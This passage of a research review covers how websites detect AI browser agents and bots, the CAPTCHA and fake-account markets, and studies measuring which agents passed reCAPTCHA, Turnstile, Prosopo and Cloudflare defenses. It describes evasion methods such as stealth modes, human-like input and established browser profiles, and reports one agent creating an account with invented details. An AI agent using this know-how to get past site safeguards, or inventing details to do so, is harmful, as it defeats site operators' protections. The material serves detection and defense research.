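The classifier recovers after retraining for two reasons. First, a random delay blurs the differences between models but doesn't remove them. Suppose one model averages 4 seconds per action and another averages 9. Adding the same kind of random delay to both raises their averages equally, so they stay 5 seconds apart. The old classifier fails because it was trained on the old timings, but retraining lets it learn the new ones. Second, delays don't change the model's choices, and the retrained classifier gave more weight to where the model clicked, how often it followed links, and how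 often it pressed keys such as Enter and the arrows.

Giving every model the same browsing instructions had a similar effect. In a test with four models, the score fell from 92% to 44%, then rose to 96% after retraining. Both defenses can still create work for a website, because it needs labeled sessions recorded under the new conditions before it can retrain.

The fingerprints were specific to the harness and the site. A classifier trained on Midscene.js and tested on Browser Use, or the reverse, did about as well as guessing. Training on sessions from both harnesses brought the score back to between 74% and 81%. A classifier trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, scored below 30%. Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed that the site had already identified the visitor as an agent, so they included no human visitors, and their high scores don't show whether agents pass for people.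 They are more worried about security, since the operator of a malicious site could identify the model and choose an attack known to work on it.

### Imitated input is older than screen control

Programs imitated human input before AI companies sold agents that work from screenshots, and researchers used these imitations for both defense and testing. According to Wang and colleagues, *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2022) evaluated synthetic mouse movements as training data for bot detectors, and later work did the same with keystrokes. People who study the web with automated browsers also wanted realistic input. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a study of website blocking, cites HLISA, a 2021 tool that let Selenium scripts interact with pages in a more human-like way.

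In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), a CAPTCHA solver controlled through Selenium faced fewer challenges once it moved the pointer, even crudely. Moving it like a real person is harder. Liu and Cui (2024) trained a generator to do this in *DMTG*, and it reduced the accuracy of bot detectors by about 5% to 10% on average compared with other generators.

Tests in 2026 gave mixed results on whether AI agents can avoid detection by imitating people. Zhu and colleagues tried several ways to make phone agents' gestures and timing more human. These often defeated simple rules that checked a single quantity, such as the duration of a tap. But classifiers trained on many features together mostly still detected the agents, often with more than 95% accuracy. One method filled the pauses with small, pointless gestures. This defeated the rule that checked intervals, but the gestures were so repetitive that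 they could make the agent easier to detect overall.

The browser's control software can also reveal an agent whose movements are realistic. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested classifiers that sort visitors into people and bots. Three accepted between 30% and 39% of AI agents as human. A fourth caught every agent, but it relied on events that were missing from sessions run through Playwright, such as raw pointer movements before a click. These gaps come from the automation software, not from how a model reasons. Nilforushan and colleagues, describing the same research, report that the gaps remained even when the researchers replayed movements recorded from real people.

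Nilforushan and colleagues then tested a more capable adversary that had learned to imitate human input. Existing detectors classified the imitation as human. Detectors retrained on it regained much of their ability to distinguish it from human input, and the timing between actions still differed from people's. The comparison on web forms used only 11 human sessions, all by researchers from an earlier study, so it can't establish how closely the imitation matches people in general. Still, the results show that a detector's success against agents in their default settings is weak evidence that it will catch deliberately disguised ones.

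None of this imitation came from the ability to understand a screenshot. Zhu and colleagues put theirs in a separate program outside the model, so that it would work with any agent. Such a program needs only the pointer's destination, which can come from a model that has looked at the page or from a line in a script.

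## How did bot operators reach websites before AI agents?

Before AI agents, people who ran bots at scale used scripts to carry out the steps on a page and usually bought whatever the scripts couldn't supply. If a website blocked their network address, showed a CAPTCHA or asked for a phone number, they could pay a specialist for another address, a solved CAPTCHA or a working number. Some sellers offered ready-made accounts, so the buyer didn't have to sign up at all.

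This trade sets the baseline for judging how much screen-control agents add to what bot operators could already do. An agent that can solve a CAPTCHA adds little for an operator who could already buy the answer for a tenth of a cent.

### People who solved CAPTCHAs for pay

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the CAPTCHA-solving market as both customers and workers. Between September 2009 and February 2010, they sent CAPTCHAs from popular websites to eight solving services, normally one every five minutes. They also opened worker accounts at two of the businesses that supplied the labor. To avoid helping anyone get into a website, they didn't solve the images they received as workers but sent each one back to the same service as paying customers.

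In a typical transaction, a script filled in the sign-up form for an email account. When the CAPTCHA appeared, the script sent a copy of the image to the solving service. A worker typed the text, and the service returned it to the script, which submitted the form. In one arrangement, the customer paid $2 per 1,000 answers and the worker earned $1. The median answer took 14 seconds, which was within most websites' time limits, and seven of the eight services were right at least 86% of the time.

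List prices ranged from $1 to $20 per 1,000 answers, but a wrong or late answer was useless to the customer. If a service charged $2 per 1,000 and 70% of its answers were correct and on time, 1,000 usable answers cost $2.86 ($2 / 0.70). An expensive service could therefore be the better deal for someone who needed answers within a few seconds.

Wages for solving CAPTCHAs fell quickly because anyone with an internet connection could do the work. Advertised rates were as high as $10 per 1,000 answers in 2007, but some workers earned only $0.50 per 1,000 by 2010. Over the same period, recruiters turned from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. To find out where the workers lived, Motoyama and colleagues submitted images with instructions to enter the current time. About 78% of the answers that gave a time matched the time zone China uses.

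Software couldn't compete with workers at these wages. Suppose a program cost $10,000 to develop and solved 30% of the CAPTCHAs it tried. At $0.50 per 1,000 answers, the same money would buy 20 million answers from workers, so the program would need about 67 million attempts to break even. A website could change its CAPTCHA long before that. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried software and given up because each new solver stopped working too soon. Workers adapted more easily. When Microsoft introduced a test that asked visitors to pick out the cats in 12 pictures of cats and dogs, one service supported it within five weeks. The service charged double its usual price and got 46.5% of the answers right.

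Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is better understood as a cost than as a barrier. They used an earlier estimate that one spam email advertising pharmaceuticals earned about $0.00001. At $1 per 1,000 answers, each CAPTCHA cost $0.001, so a spammer had to send 100 messages from a new email account to recover that cost. If the email provider closed the account sooner, the spammer lost money. The estimate was rough, but the same reasoning applies to any defense when the cost of getting past it is known.

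Prices stayed low in the following years. Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) reported $0.70 to $1 per 1,000 answers, depending on volume. These prices are mostly for distorted text, which a worker can solve from a copy of the image. They don't show the cost of passing a newer test that scores the visitor's own browser and behavior, which a worker in another country can't supply by typing an answer.

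### Addresses from other people's homes

Websites can easily block a script that sends thousands of requests from one address, so operators also bought access to other addresses. Mi, Feng and colleagues (2019) describe *Resident Evil* as the first study of companies that sell access to residential proxies.

The security company TrendAI, in *The Rise of Residential Proxies and Its Impact on Cyber Risk*, dates the first residential proxy providers to around 2014 and notes that some now claim to have millions of addresses. According to Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*, a large part of the supply comes from devices infected with malware. Providers also rent household addresses in bulk from internet companies. Other addresses come from people who install an app that pays them for spare bandwidth, or who unknowingly agree to share their connection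 when they accept the terms of a free app.

Proxies have legitimate uses, such as checking how a site looks from another country. hCaptcha's *Are all residential proxy services criminal organizations?* (2025) found a large gap between the uses that providers advertise and the traffic it observed, based on tens of millions of addresses. hCaptcha sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A website that blocks a residential proxy address may also block the household that shares it.

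Large address pools existed before residential proxies became a big business. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought Twitter accounts in bulk, and Twitter gave them the network addresses that the sellers had used to register those accounts. They estimated the size of each seller's pool using capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count fish. They took accounts that one seller had registered within 24 hours and split them into an earlier and a later half. The estimate is:

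N = (m + 1)(c + 1) / (r + 1) − 1

N is the size of the pool, m is the number of addresses in the earlier half, c is the number in the later half, and r is the number that appear in both. With 500 addresses in each half and 11 in both, N is about 20,900. If the two halves shared 100 addresses, N would be about 2,500, because frequent repeats suggest a small pool.

The largest pool contained an estimated 21,800 IP addresses on a single day, and the tenth largest about 4,400. Thomas and colleagues believe the sellers owned or rented access to thousands of hacked computers. The accounts the researchers bought came from addresses in 164 countries, so blocking a few countries or networks would have achieved little.

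### Accounts by the thousand

With Twitter's permission, Thomas and colleagues bought 121,027 accounts from 27 sellers over ten months in 2012 and 2013. An account cost between 1 and 20 cents, with a median of 4 cents. Sellers delivered 70% of the orders within a day because many kept accounts in stock. The median account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and sellers advertised age as an advantage. Twitter needed stronger evidence of abuse before it would close an older account.

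The sellers relied on other parts of the underground market. They had confirmed an email address for 77% of the accounts, mostly using fraudulent Hotmail, Yahoo and Mail.ru accounts. Accounts with a confirmed address cost an average of $47 per 1,000, compared with $30 without one. Twitter also required a CAPTCHA when too many registrations came from one IP address. The sellers failed 92% of the registration attempts that triggered this check, but they could keep trying until they had enough accounts.

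Customers also faced fraud. One seller tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times. After the sale, someone logged back into 10% of the accounts the researchers bought, and 6% were apparently also sold to another customer.

Phone checks raised prices much more than email checks. For a follow-up study, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and examined a random sample of 300,000 more with Google's help. Phone checks are supposed to make each account cost as much as a phone number, but sellers avoided much of that cost by using free internet phone services and short-lived numbers from countries such as India. Even so, phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times more than unverified ones, according to the study's slides.

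The table brings together prices from Motoyama and colleagues and from the two studies of account sellers.

| What the operator bought | Price | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA answers from people | $1–20 per 1,000 | 2009–10 |
| CAPTCHA answers from people | $0.70 per 1,000 | 2014 |
| CAPTCHA software with 50% accuracy | $30 per month | 2014 |
| 15,000–30,000 proxy addresses | $250 per month | 2014 |
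| Email accounts | $5–8 per 1,000 | 2014 |
| Twitter accounts | $10–200 per 1,000 | 2012–13 |
| Facebook accounts without phone verification | About $100 per 1,000 | 2012–13 |
| Facebook accounts with phone verification | $450–1,500 per 1,000 | 2012–13 |
| Phone verification on its own | $100–250 per 1,000 | 2012–13 |

The 2013 study could test only the Twitter accounts, so some of the Facebook offers may have been scams. It's unclear whether the proxy price was for household addresses, which may have cost more. All of these prices are more than a decade old, so they show that the trade was cheap and well organized then, but not what an operator pays today.

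### Half a million bought visits

More recently, Venugopalan and colleagues, whose consistency rules compare a browser's reported attributes with one another, tested two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, against real bots. They ran both detectors on one website and bought traffic to it from 20 services that advertised their traffic as realistic. They gave each service a different secret address on the site so they could tell which seller had sent each visit.

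This design solved a problem with earlier research. In *Good Bot, Bad Bot* (2021), Li, Azad and colleagues set up websites to attract bots and judged them by what they did, such as trying stolen passwords or ignoring robots.txt. That method can't single out the bots built to look as human as possible. It also misses bots that only load a page, which is all the purchased traffic had to do. Publishers buy such traffic so they can charge advertisers for views that no person made.

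Between September and November 2023, the site received 507,080 requests from the 20 services. DataDome detected 55.44% of them and BotD detected 47.07%. Their advertised overall accuracy is 99% for DataDome and 99.5% for BotD. Those claims could still hold for ordinary traffic, most of which doesn't come from sellers who promise to evade detection.

Evasion rates varied widely between services. One sent about 55,000 requests, of which 75% evaded DataDome but only 10% evaded BotD. Another sent 4,219 requests, all of which evaded BotD but only 11% of which evaded DataDome. Because the two detectors often missed different bots, the figures for individual services imply that at most about 28% of all requests evaded both.

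About 83% of the bots' requests came from networks on public block lists, such as those of cloud companies, and roughly half of these still got past each detector, so good network addresses don't explain the bots' success. The bots that got through had different browser fingerprints from those that didn't, and many of the fingerprints were false. Visitors claiming to use iPhones reported 83 different screen resolutions, although real iPhones had only 12. One seller promised visits from Europe. Almost all of its network addresses were there, but only 56% of the browsers reported a matching time zone.

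Venugopalan and colleagues turned such contradictions into rules and added them to each detector's decisions:

| Method | Detected with DataDome | Detected with BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 55.44% | 47.07% |
| With rules comparing visits over time | 56.53% | 48.09% |
| With rules comparing attributes within a visit | 76.04% | 70.33% |
| With both sets of rules | 76.88% | 70.86% |

With the rules in place, 48% fewer requests evaded DataDome and 45% fewer evaded BotD. Nearly all of the improvement came from comparing attributes within a single visit. When the researchers wrote the rules using 80% of the requests and tested them on the other 20%, detection fell by less than half a percentage point. But both groups came from the same sellers, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would catch requests from a new seller.

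The false-alarm test covered only 2,206 requests from students at one university. The rules also flagged every visit from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location, because the browser's time zone didn't match its network address. Many websites already block Tor, but a site that wants to serve those visitors would need to offer them a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them.

Bot operators can respond by keeping their browser attributes consistent with one another. The smallest of the 20 services sent 382 requests, but 97% of them evaded both detectors, and the new rules caught fewer than 8%. Venugopalan and colleagues expect this consistency to be difficult because browser attributes depend on one another in many subtle ways. It is easier for an operator who uses a real, unaltered device, since its attributes already agree.

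### How much traffic is automated?

Estimates of the bot share of web traffic depend on who is counting and what they count as a bot. Industry estimates range from 30% to 50%. Venugopalan and colleagues cite a figure of 49.6% from Imperva, a security company that Thales owns. Imperva classed 64.5% of those bots as malicious, which works out to 32% of all traffic.

"Malicious" has no standard meaning either. Under the behavioral definition in *Good Bot, Bad Bot*, a program that tries stolen passwords is malicious, but one that loads a page to inflate the page's advertising revenue might not be, even though the advertiser loses money.

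Companies that sell bot protection rely on their own detectors to estimate bot traffic, so they may count a bot that evades detection as a person. Suppose 400 of a site's 1,000 visits are automated and the detector catches 55% of those. It would report 220 automated visits, or 22% of traffic, instead of 40%. False alarms would raise the estimate. The share of bot traffic also doesn't measure how often bots succeed, because a blocked request and a successful purchase can both count as bot traffic.

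### Which services had bots already reached?

Even if bots had already reached most web services, how much screen control adds depends on what the bot needs to do there.

Bots could already read many public pages before screen-control agents existed, and the evidence is stronger for this than for other kinds of access. Few of the popular sites in Vastel and colleagues' 2018 test blocked an openly automated browser from their home page. The bought visits show that many bots could also load a page protected by a commercial detector. Some sites certainly block bots more effectively, and neither study tested how many pages a bot could read before a site cut it off.

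The creation of free accounts is also well documented, at least for the largest services. The studies found sellers offering accounts at Twitter, Google, Facebook, Hotmail and Yahoo. Gmail accounts sold for about $8 per 1,000 until Google started sending text-message codes to some new users, after which they were hard to find at any price, according to anecdotal evidence Motoyama and colleagues reported in 2010. By 2012 and 2013, sellers were advertising phone-verified Google accounts for $30 to $500 per 1,000. The check seems to have interrupted the supply and raised the price without ending the trade.

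It is mostly an assumption that bot operators could get into smaller services. While working at two CAPTCHA-solving labor sites, Motoyama and colleagues recorded more than 50,000 CAPTCHAs. The five most common types made up 76% of the total at one site and 91% at the other. Operators concentrated on valuable targets, and a lack of demand for accounts elsewhere doesn't prove that those websites were easy to enter. Bulk sellers could also tolerate many failures. If 92 out of 100 attempts fail, a seller still has eight accounts to sell, but a person who sends an agent to use one particular service needs that attempt to work.

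Keeping accounts active was harder than creating them, though the evidence is mixed. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that Thomas and colleagues had bought and left unused. But the researchers found patterns in how the sellers named and registered accounts, and used them to identify several million more. Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of all the accounts these sellers had registered. Of 14,067 accounts that the researchers bought immediately afterward, 90% no longer worked on arrival. Within two weeks the sellers had resumed business with no clear rise in prices, but 54% of a new batch of 6,879 accounts still didn't work on arrival.

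The scale was large despite these losses. In typical months, the 27 sellers had registered 10% to 20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam, and their total revenue for the year was between $127,000 and $459,000. Disposable accounts could therefore support a business, but this isn't evidence that a bot could keep a single account in good standing for years, which matters more when the account holds money or a reputation.

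Someone trying to take over an existing account may face a second check that the owner has added. According to the security company Duo, Google and two universities studied more than 1.2 million accounts and found that a code texted to a recovery phone blocked all of the automated attacks, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. A simple check could therefore protect an existing account from an ordinary script, even while sellers were creating new accounts in bulk.

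The claim is weakest for moving money. Ticket resellers had automated some purchases, and Ticketmaster won a default judgment against RMG Technologies, which sold software for getting past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA. But the judgment doesn't establish how often the software worked. Spam and advertising fraud earned far more than account sales, and some pharmaceutical spam programs brought in tens of millions of dollars, but a customer or an advertiser made the payments in those schemes. None of these studies tested whether a bot could open a bank account, pass an identity check or authorize a transfer.

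## Do AI agents get past defenses that stop scripts?

Some AI agents get past defenses that stop ordinary scripts, but the agents that succeeded in tests also used different browsers, profiles and harnesses from the scripts. In the most direct comparison, Fayolle and colleagues sent agents and scripts to the same protected websites in early 2026.

### Twelve tools at nine protected sites

The researchers built ten versions of a small website about clocks, left one unprotected and put different defenses on the other nine. Each page had a form for publishing a short post. A visit succeeded if the visitor submitted the form with a code that the page had just generated, which showed that the visitor had loaded the live page. Between January 28 and February 24, 2026, the researchers started 1,449 visits. People made 40 of them, HTTP clients and scripted browsers made 330, and six AI agents made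 1,079.

Two sites relied on robots.txt or a user-agent filter, and these stopped only Scrapy, a scraping tool that obeys robots.txt by default. Five sites had one stronger defense each:

- reCAPTCHA v3 is a Google service that scores each visit in the background and shows no puzzle.
- Prosopo is an open-source CAPTCHA that can require the visitor to respond.
- Anubis sets the browser a proof-of-work calculation.
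- Turnstile, from Cloudflare, checks the browser in the background and sometimes asks the visitor to tick a box.
- The last site combined two free Cloudflare tools, Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots.

| Visitor | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Anubis | Turnstile | Free Cloudflare tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| cURL, wget, Scrapy | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
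| Selenium, Playwright, Puppeteer | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| OpenClaw (Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome (Sonnet 4.5) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome (Opus 4.5) | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Skyvern | Failed | Timed out | Passed | Passed | Passed |
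| Browser Use (local or cloud) | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use (cloud, stealth mode) | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Crawl4AI | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Crawl4AI (stealth mode) | Failed | Failed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Crawl4AI ("undetected" mode) | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The scripted browsers passed three of the five defenses in their default configurations. They failed at Prosopo and Turnstile, which flagged their visits and presented a challenge that the scripts were not written to answer.

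OpenClaw passed everything with either of its two models, and so did Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5. ChatGPT Agent passed Prosopo but not Turnstile, which left the page in a verification state without explicitly refusing it. Fayolle and colleagues suspect something in the agent's HTTP headers prevented a quick decision. Their prompt also told agents to give up if they hadn't gained access after 15 seconds or one retry, so a slow check counted as a failure.

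Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, citing safety rules against bypassing human-verification checks, and the researchers recorded these refusals as blocks. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the Prosopo page in a loop or tried to open an account on Prosopo's own website with invented details. When the ordinary prompt failed, the researchers tried another that gave agents more freedom to get around the defense, but it didn't improve the overall success rate.

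The last two sites combined several defenses. One used robots.txt, user-agent filtering, Prosopo and Anubis, and the other replaced Prosopo and Anubis with Turnstile and the free Cloudflare tools. Every visitor that passed each defense separately also passed the combination, except the cloud version of Browser Use with the company's own model, which failed the Cloudflare combination. Combining defenses therefore helped mainly because different visitors failed different defenses.

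The results are less certain than the table suggests. Most versions of an agent or script averaged about five visits per site, and each HTTP client averaged one. Even five successes in five visits would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 55%.

### Stealth modes sometimes made agents easier to stop

Browser Use and Crawl4AI both offer modes meant to hide automation. The cloud version of Browser Use passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's free tools in its default mode but failed both in stealth mode.

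Network addresses probably explain most of the difference. The cloud version used residential proxies in its default mode, but the address-reputation service IPLocate labeled 98% of the stealth-mode addresses as hosting infrastructure. Fayolle and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company intended this or misconfigured its cloud service. They found no notable differences between the browser fingerprints in the two modes.

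Crawl4AI's stealth mode altered the browser's HTTP headers, made visits appear to come from links on unrelated websites, and reported a notification setting that doesn't exist in the web standard. It failed reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile, which the default version had passed, but got past the free Cloudflare tools, which had blocked the default version. Compared with the default, the separate "undetected" mode lost access only at reCAPTCHA v3 and gained access at the free Cloudflare tools and the Cloudflare combination.

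Other studies have found disguises that work. Many of the bots that Venugopalan and colleagues tested evaded commercial detectors by altering their fingerprints. More recently, Nilforushan and colleagues found that an agent remained detectable when they changed only its browser or only its behavior, but changing both let it evade every check in their benchmark. The stealth modes that Fayolle and colleagues tested may have been poor disguises.

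### Did screenshots make the difference?

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, the agents that passed every defense, had advantages besides AI. Both ran locally in ordinary Chrome, from university IP addresses with a good reputation. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern, the two tools that worked mainly from screenshots, each failed at least one defense. But both ran in the cloud, so their failures don't show that working from screenshots is a disadvantage.

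IP address reputation can't explain why the local agents did better than the scripts, because both ran on the same laptops and university network. On some visits, Selenium also used the same version of Chrome as OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome. However, Selenium's browser carried the usual automation flag, and its scripts couldn't answer a challenge. Avoiding automation frameworks can't explain OpenClaw's success either, because it acts through Playwright. Its source code mentions reducing the signs of automation, which is another difference from a default script.

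The browser profiles differed too. OpenClaw kept its cookies between visits, and Claude for Chrome shared at least one cookie with the human visits. Cloudflare uses a cookie to remember that a browser has passed its check, so a browser with a saved profile may avoid a challenge that a fresh browser would face. Fayolle and colleagues didn't test how much this affected the results.

Crawl4AI passed Turnstile in its default mode without using screenshots. It reads the DOM and acts through Playwright, and it used the same Chromium version as the researchers' plain Playwright script, which failed. Crawl4AI had an easier task, since it only had to retrieve the page's code and didn't need to submit the form. Still, something other than looking at the page must have let it through, such as how it configured the browser.

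Prosopo is a better test of what the model adds. OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Agent all found and used the verification button without a developer scripting that step. The harness, and possibly its safety instructions, also affected whether the same model passed. Sonnet 4.5 passed in OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome but failed in the local version of Browser Use, which sometimes identified the right element but failed to click it. Opus 4.5 passed in OpenClaw but failed in Claude for Chrome.

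The scripts in Fayolle and colleagues' tests might also have passed Turnstile if the researchers had connected them to a commercial service that solves challenges. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such services, six of which supported Turnstile. All six returned an answer that Cloudflare accepted in each of 100 attempts.

The comparison supports the conclusion that a model that can respond to unexpected challenges in an ordinary browser can get past some defenses that stop a script with no prepared response. The results don't show that the model needs to see pixels, so they don't support the broader claim that screen control beats scripts.

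### Changing the browser but not the agent

Ousat and colleagues came closer to separating these causes. They took four open-source agents and ran each of them in four browser setups:

1. the Chromium browser that came with the agent;
2. an ordinary Chrome incognito window;
3. Chrome with a new profile and a new Google account;
4. Chrome with an established profile and Google account.

Each agent tried to log in to a test site 20 times for every combination of browser and defense. Each agent clicked and typed the same way throughout, so the researchers could attribute a change in its results to the browser setup.

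The agents passed reCAPTCHA v3 only with the established profile. In the other three setups, every agent scored 0.1, well below the usual passing score of 0.5. With the established profile, each of the four agents passed in at least 18 of 20 attempts, with scores between 0.7 and 1.0. The few failures happened because the agent didn't finish logging in. The established profile combined an account, cookies and browsing history, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most.

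Turnstile admitted Browser Use in every setup and rejected OpenManus in every setup. It rejected Skyvern and SeeAct in their bundled Chromium but admitted both in ordinary Chrome, even with no browsing history or account. Ousat and colleagues attribute these differences partly to how each agent delivers its input. For example, OpenManus can activate a button without any pointer movement, while Browser Use sends a fuller sequence of pointer and keyboard events.

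SeeAct gained no visible advantage from using screenshots to choose what to click. On Turnstile, it matched Skyvern and did worse than Browser Use, both of which combine screenshots with the DOM. On the background version of reCAPTCHA v2, SeeAct failed even with the established profile, while Browser Use and Skyvern passed with it. The agents also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of screenshots, but the results don't support the idea that screenshots are what gets an agent admitted.

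The reCAPTCHA v3 verdict depended on the browser and account, and changing the model had no effect on it either. Ousat and colleagues ran Skyvern and Browser Use with four models in the established profile, making 100 attempts with each pairing. Login completion rates varied with the model, from 55% to 99%, but every finished login scored at least 0.9.

The results for reCAPTCHA v3 conflict with Fayolle and colleagues' finding that scripts in default browsers could pass it. Both studies may be right about their own sites, since the score can vary by site and over time, and Google doesn't disclose how it calculates it. Ousat and colleagues kept their pages public for more than eight months and had people visit them several times a week, because a new site might give the service too little traffic to judge visitors well. Fayolle and colleagues hosted theirs under a random domain name to keep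 ordinary visitors away. Neither team tested whether this difference in traffic explains the conflicting results.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Ousat and colleagues didn't run a traditional script in the same browser setups or switch one agent between screenshots and the DOM. A fuller experiment would compare three controllers: a script, a model that reads the DOM, and the same model working from screenshots. It would test each controller with two ways of delivering input, two browser profiles and two kinds of network address, making 24 combinations. At 20 visits per combination, that would take 480 visits for each defense.

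The researchers would measure what screenshots add by comparing the model with and without them, keeping everything else the same. If both versions passed equally often, screenshots would have made no measurable difference. They would measure what the model adds by comparing it with the script under the same conditions. For a fair comparison, they would also need to test a script with a prepared response to the challenge. Otherwise, the result would partly measure how much work the developer had done.

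The researchers would also need to record whether each visit triggered a challenge. Suppose a script and an agent each visit a site 20 times, and the site challenges the script every time but the agent only twice. The agent would then have a higher pass rate mainly because the site rarely flagged its browser, and only slightly because of its ability to solve challenges. The visits would also have to be in random order, since a site may be more likely to challenge an address after repeated visits.

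Twenty visits per combination would reveal large differences but not small ones. If all 20 failed, the true pass rate could still be as high as 14%. Someone running a bot at scale might accept a rate that low, as the account sellers of the 2010s did.

### Getting through without blending in

An agent can get past a defense and still be easy to recognize. Fayolle and colleagues' classifier, which was 99.3% accurate, also recognized OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome almost perfectly, even though both had passed all the defenses.

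ChatGPT Agent passed four of the five defenses in the table, even though it identifies itself in two HTTP headers, one of which carries a cryptographic signature. A website could block it by looking for those headers. When Wang and colleagues tried Cloudflare's free controls, they also found that agents could be recognized but not blocked.

The classifier's high accuracy on human visitors was measured on only 40 visits, all by the researchers. Each test used a fifth of the data, or about eight human visits, which is too few to show how often the classifier would mistake a member of the public for a bot.

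Kang and colleagues reported 100% accuracy in a test that also included behavior. Six agents each made 30 runs through seven pages, with some using models as recent as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Thirty people completed the same pages, and three traditional crawlers made 30 visits each. The researchers tested how well each type of evidence identified the visitor:

| Evidence | Accuracy |
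|---|---|
| TLS and HTTP/2 connection settings | 76.7% |
| HTTP headers | 82.0% |
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| Behavior on the page | 100% |
| All four | 100% |

The last two rows exclude the crawlers, which don't run the JavaScript that records behavior. Many of the errors made with the connection data came from confusing Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT with one another. Those errors don't matter to a site that only wants to separate agents from people.

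The perfect score depends heavily on the setup. To protect participants' privacy, all 30 people used one researcher's laptop, so the classifier could learn to recognize that laptop instead of human visitors in general. Most of the agents ran in headless Chrome and revealed this in their headers, which an agent working in a person's visible browser wouldn't do.

The behavioral data had a similar problem. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last scenario in all 30 runs, while the people completed every page. The classifier's data included which pages each visitor had reached, so a missing page could reveal an agent in this test, but on a real website people also leave before the end.

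Kang and colleagues trained the classifier on 29 runs from each group and tested it on the remaining run, repeating this until they had tested every run. This shows that the agents behaved consistently under one set of instructions. The researchers didn't test the classifier on later versions of the agents or on agents that tried to evade it. The classifier also needed time to collect evidence. After three requests, its average F1 score was only a little above 60%, so a site that had to decide immediately would make many more mistakes.

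### Why a site may admit a visitor it suspects

A website has to consider how many people it will block by mistake. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 sessions, of which 5% come from bots. Its detector catches 99% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people.

- Of the 500 bot sessions, the detector flags 495.
- Of the 9,500 human sessions, it flags 95.

If the shop blocks all 590 flagged sessions, about one in six of the blocked visitors will be a person. The general formula is:

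Human share of blocked sessions = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb]

Here b is the share of sessions from bots, s is the share of bots the detector catches, and f is the share of people it wrongly flags. The result depends strongly on b. If bots made up 40% of sessions, the same detector would flag 3,960 bots and 60 people, so only about 1.5% of blocked visitors would be human. A site under heavy attack can therefore block more aggressively than one with few bots.

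The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If the shop's detector had the 3.16% rate of Venugopalan and colleagues' rules, and bots still made up 5% of visitors, it would flag about 300 people along with the 495 bots. Nearly 38% of the blocked visitors would be human.

To bring the human share down to 1%, the shop would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one person in 1,900. Demonstrating that rate would take roughly 5,700 human sessions without an error. Fayolle and colleagues had 40 human visits and Kang and colleagues had 30, so neither study could show that its classifier was safe to use for blocking.

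The harm from a mistake also varies from page to page. A shop loses a sale if it blocks a customer but loses very little if a bot reads one product page, so it might admit suspicious visitors to the catalog and apply stricter checks at the checkout. Some site owners also want certain agents to get through. Fayolle and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a train ticket for its user, which a railway might welcome while blocking other bots.

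A site can also challenge suspicious visitors instead of blocking them. In the shop example, the 95 people flagged by mistake would lose a few seconds instead of the chance to buy something. The shop's protection would then depend on how many of the 495 flagged bots could pass the challenge.

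## What do vision models change about CAPTCHAs?

The type of challenge the shop uses determines how many of the 495 flagged bots pass. In a June 2026 benchmark of common puzzle types, the best AI model solved 90% on average, and at that rate about 446 of the bots would get in. On puzzles that another team designed to stop AI agents, the best model solved 5.9%, which would let in about 29. If the shop scored its visitors without showing a puzzle, image recognition would make little difference.

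### What each kind of challenge measures

Fayolle and colleagues describe how CAPTCHAs have expanded over two decades from distorted text to images, puzzles, audio, equations and small games. A vision model can affect some of these much more than others.

| Kind of challenge | What the visitor does | What it measures | What a vision model could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | Types the letters in a warped image | Reading | Almost the whole test |
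| Image selection | Picks the pictures that show a bus, for example | Object recognition | The answer |
| Interactive puzzle | Drags a piece into place or clicks icons in order | Recognition and precise movement, sometimes under a time limit | The answer and, in part, the movement |
| Score without a puzzle | Nothing, or ticks a box | Browser, address, cookies, history and behavior | Very little |

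Some products combine background checks with image challenges. reCAPTCHA v2, for example, shows a grid of images only if its background check of the visitor is inconclusive. A vision model that can solve the grid still can't supply a trusted IP address, a browsing history or an established account.

Checks without a puzzle are now very common. Ousat and colleagues looked for four major services on the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one on 35,786. reCAPTCHA v3, which only scores visitors, made up 67% of these deployments, and reCAPTCHA v2 made up 25%. The crawl didn't cover sign-up and login pages, where sites usually put visible challenges, so it probably undercounts puzzles.

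### Specialized solvers came first

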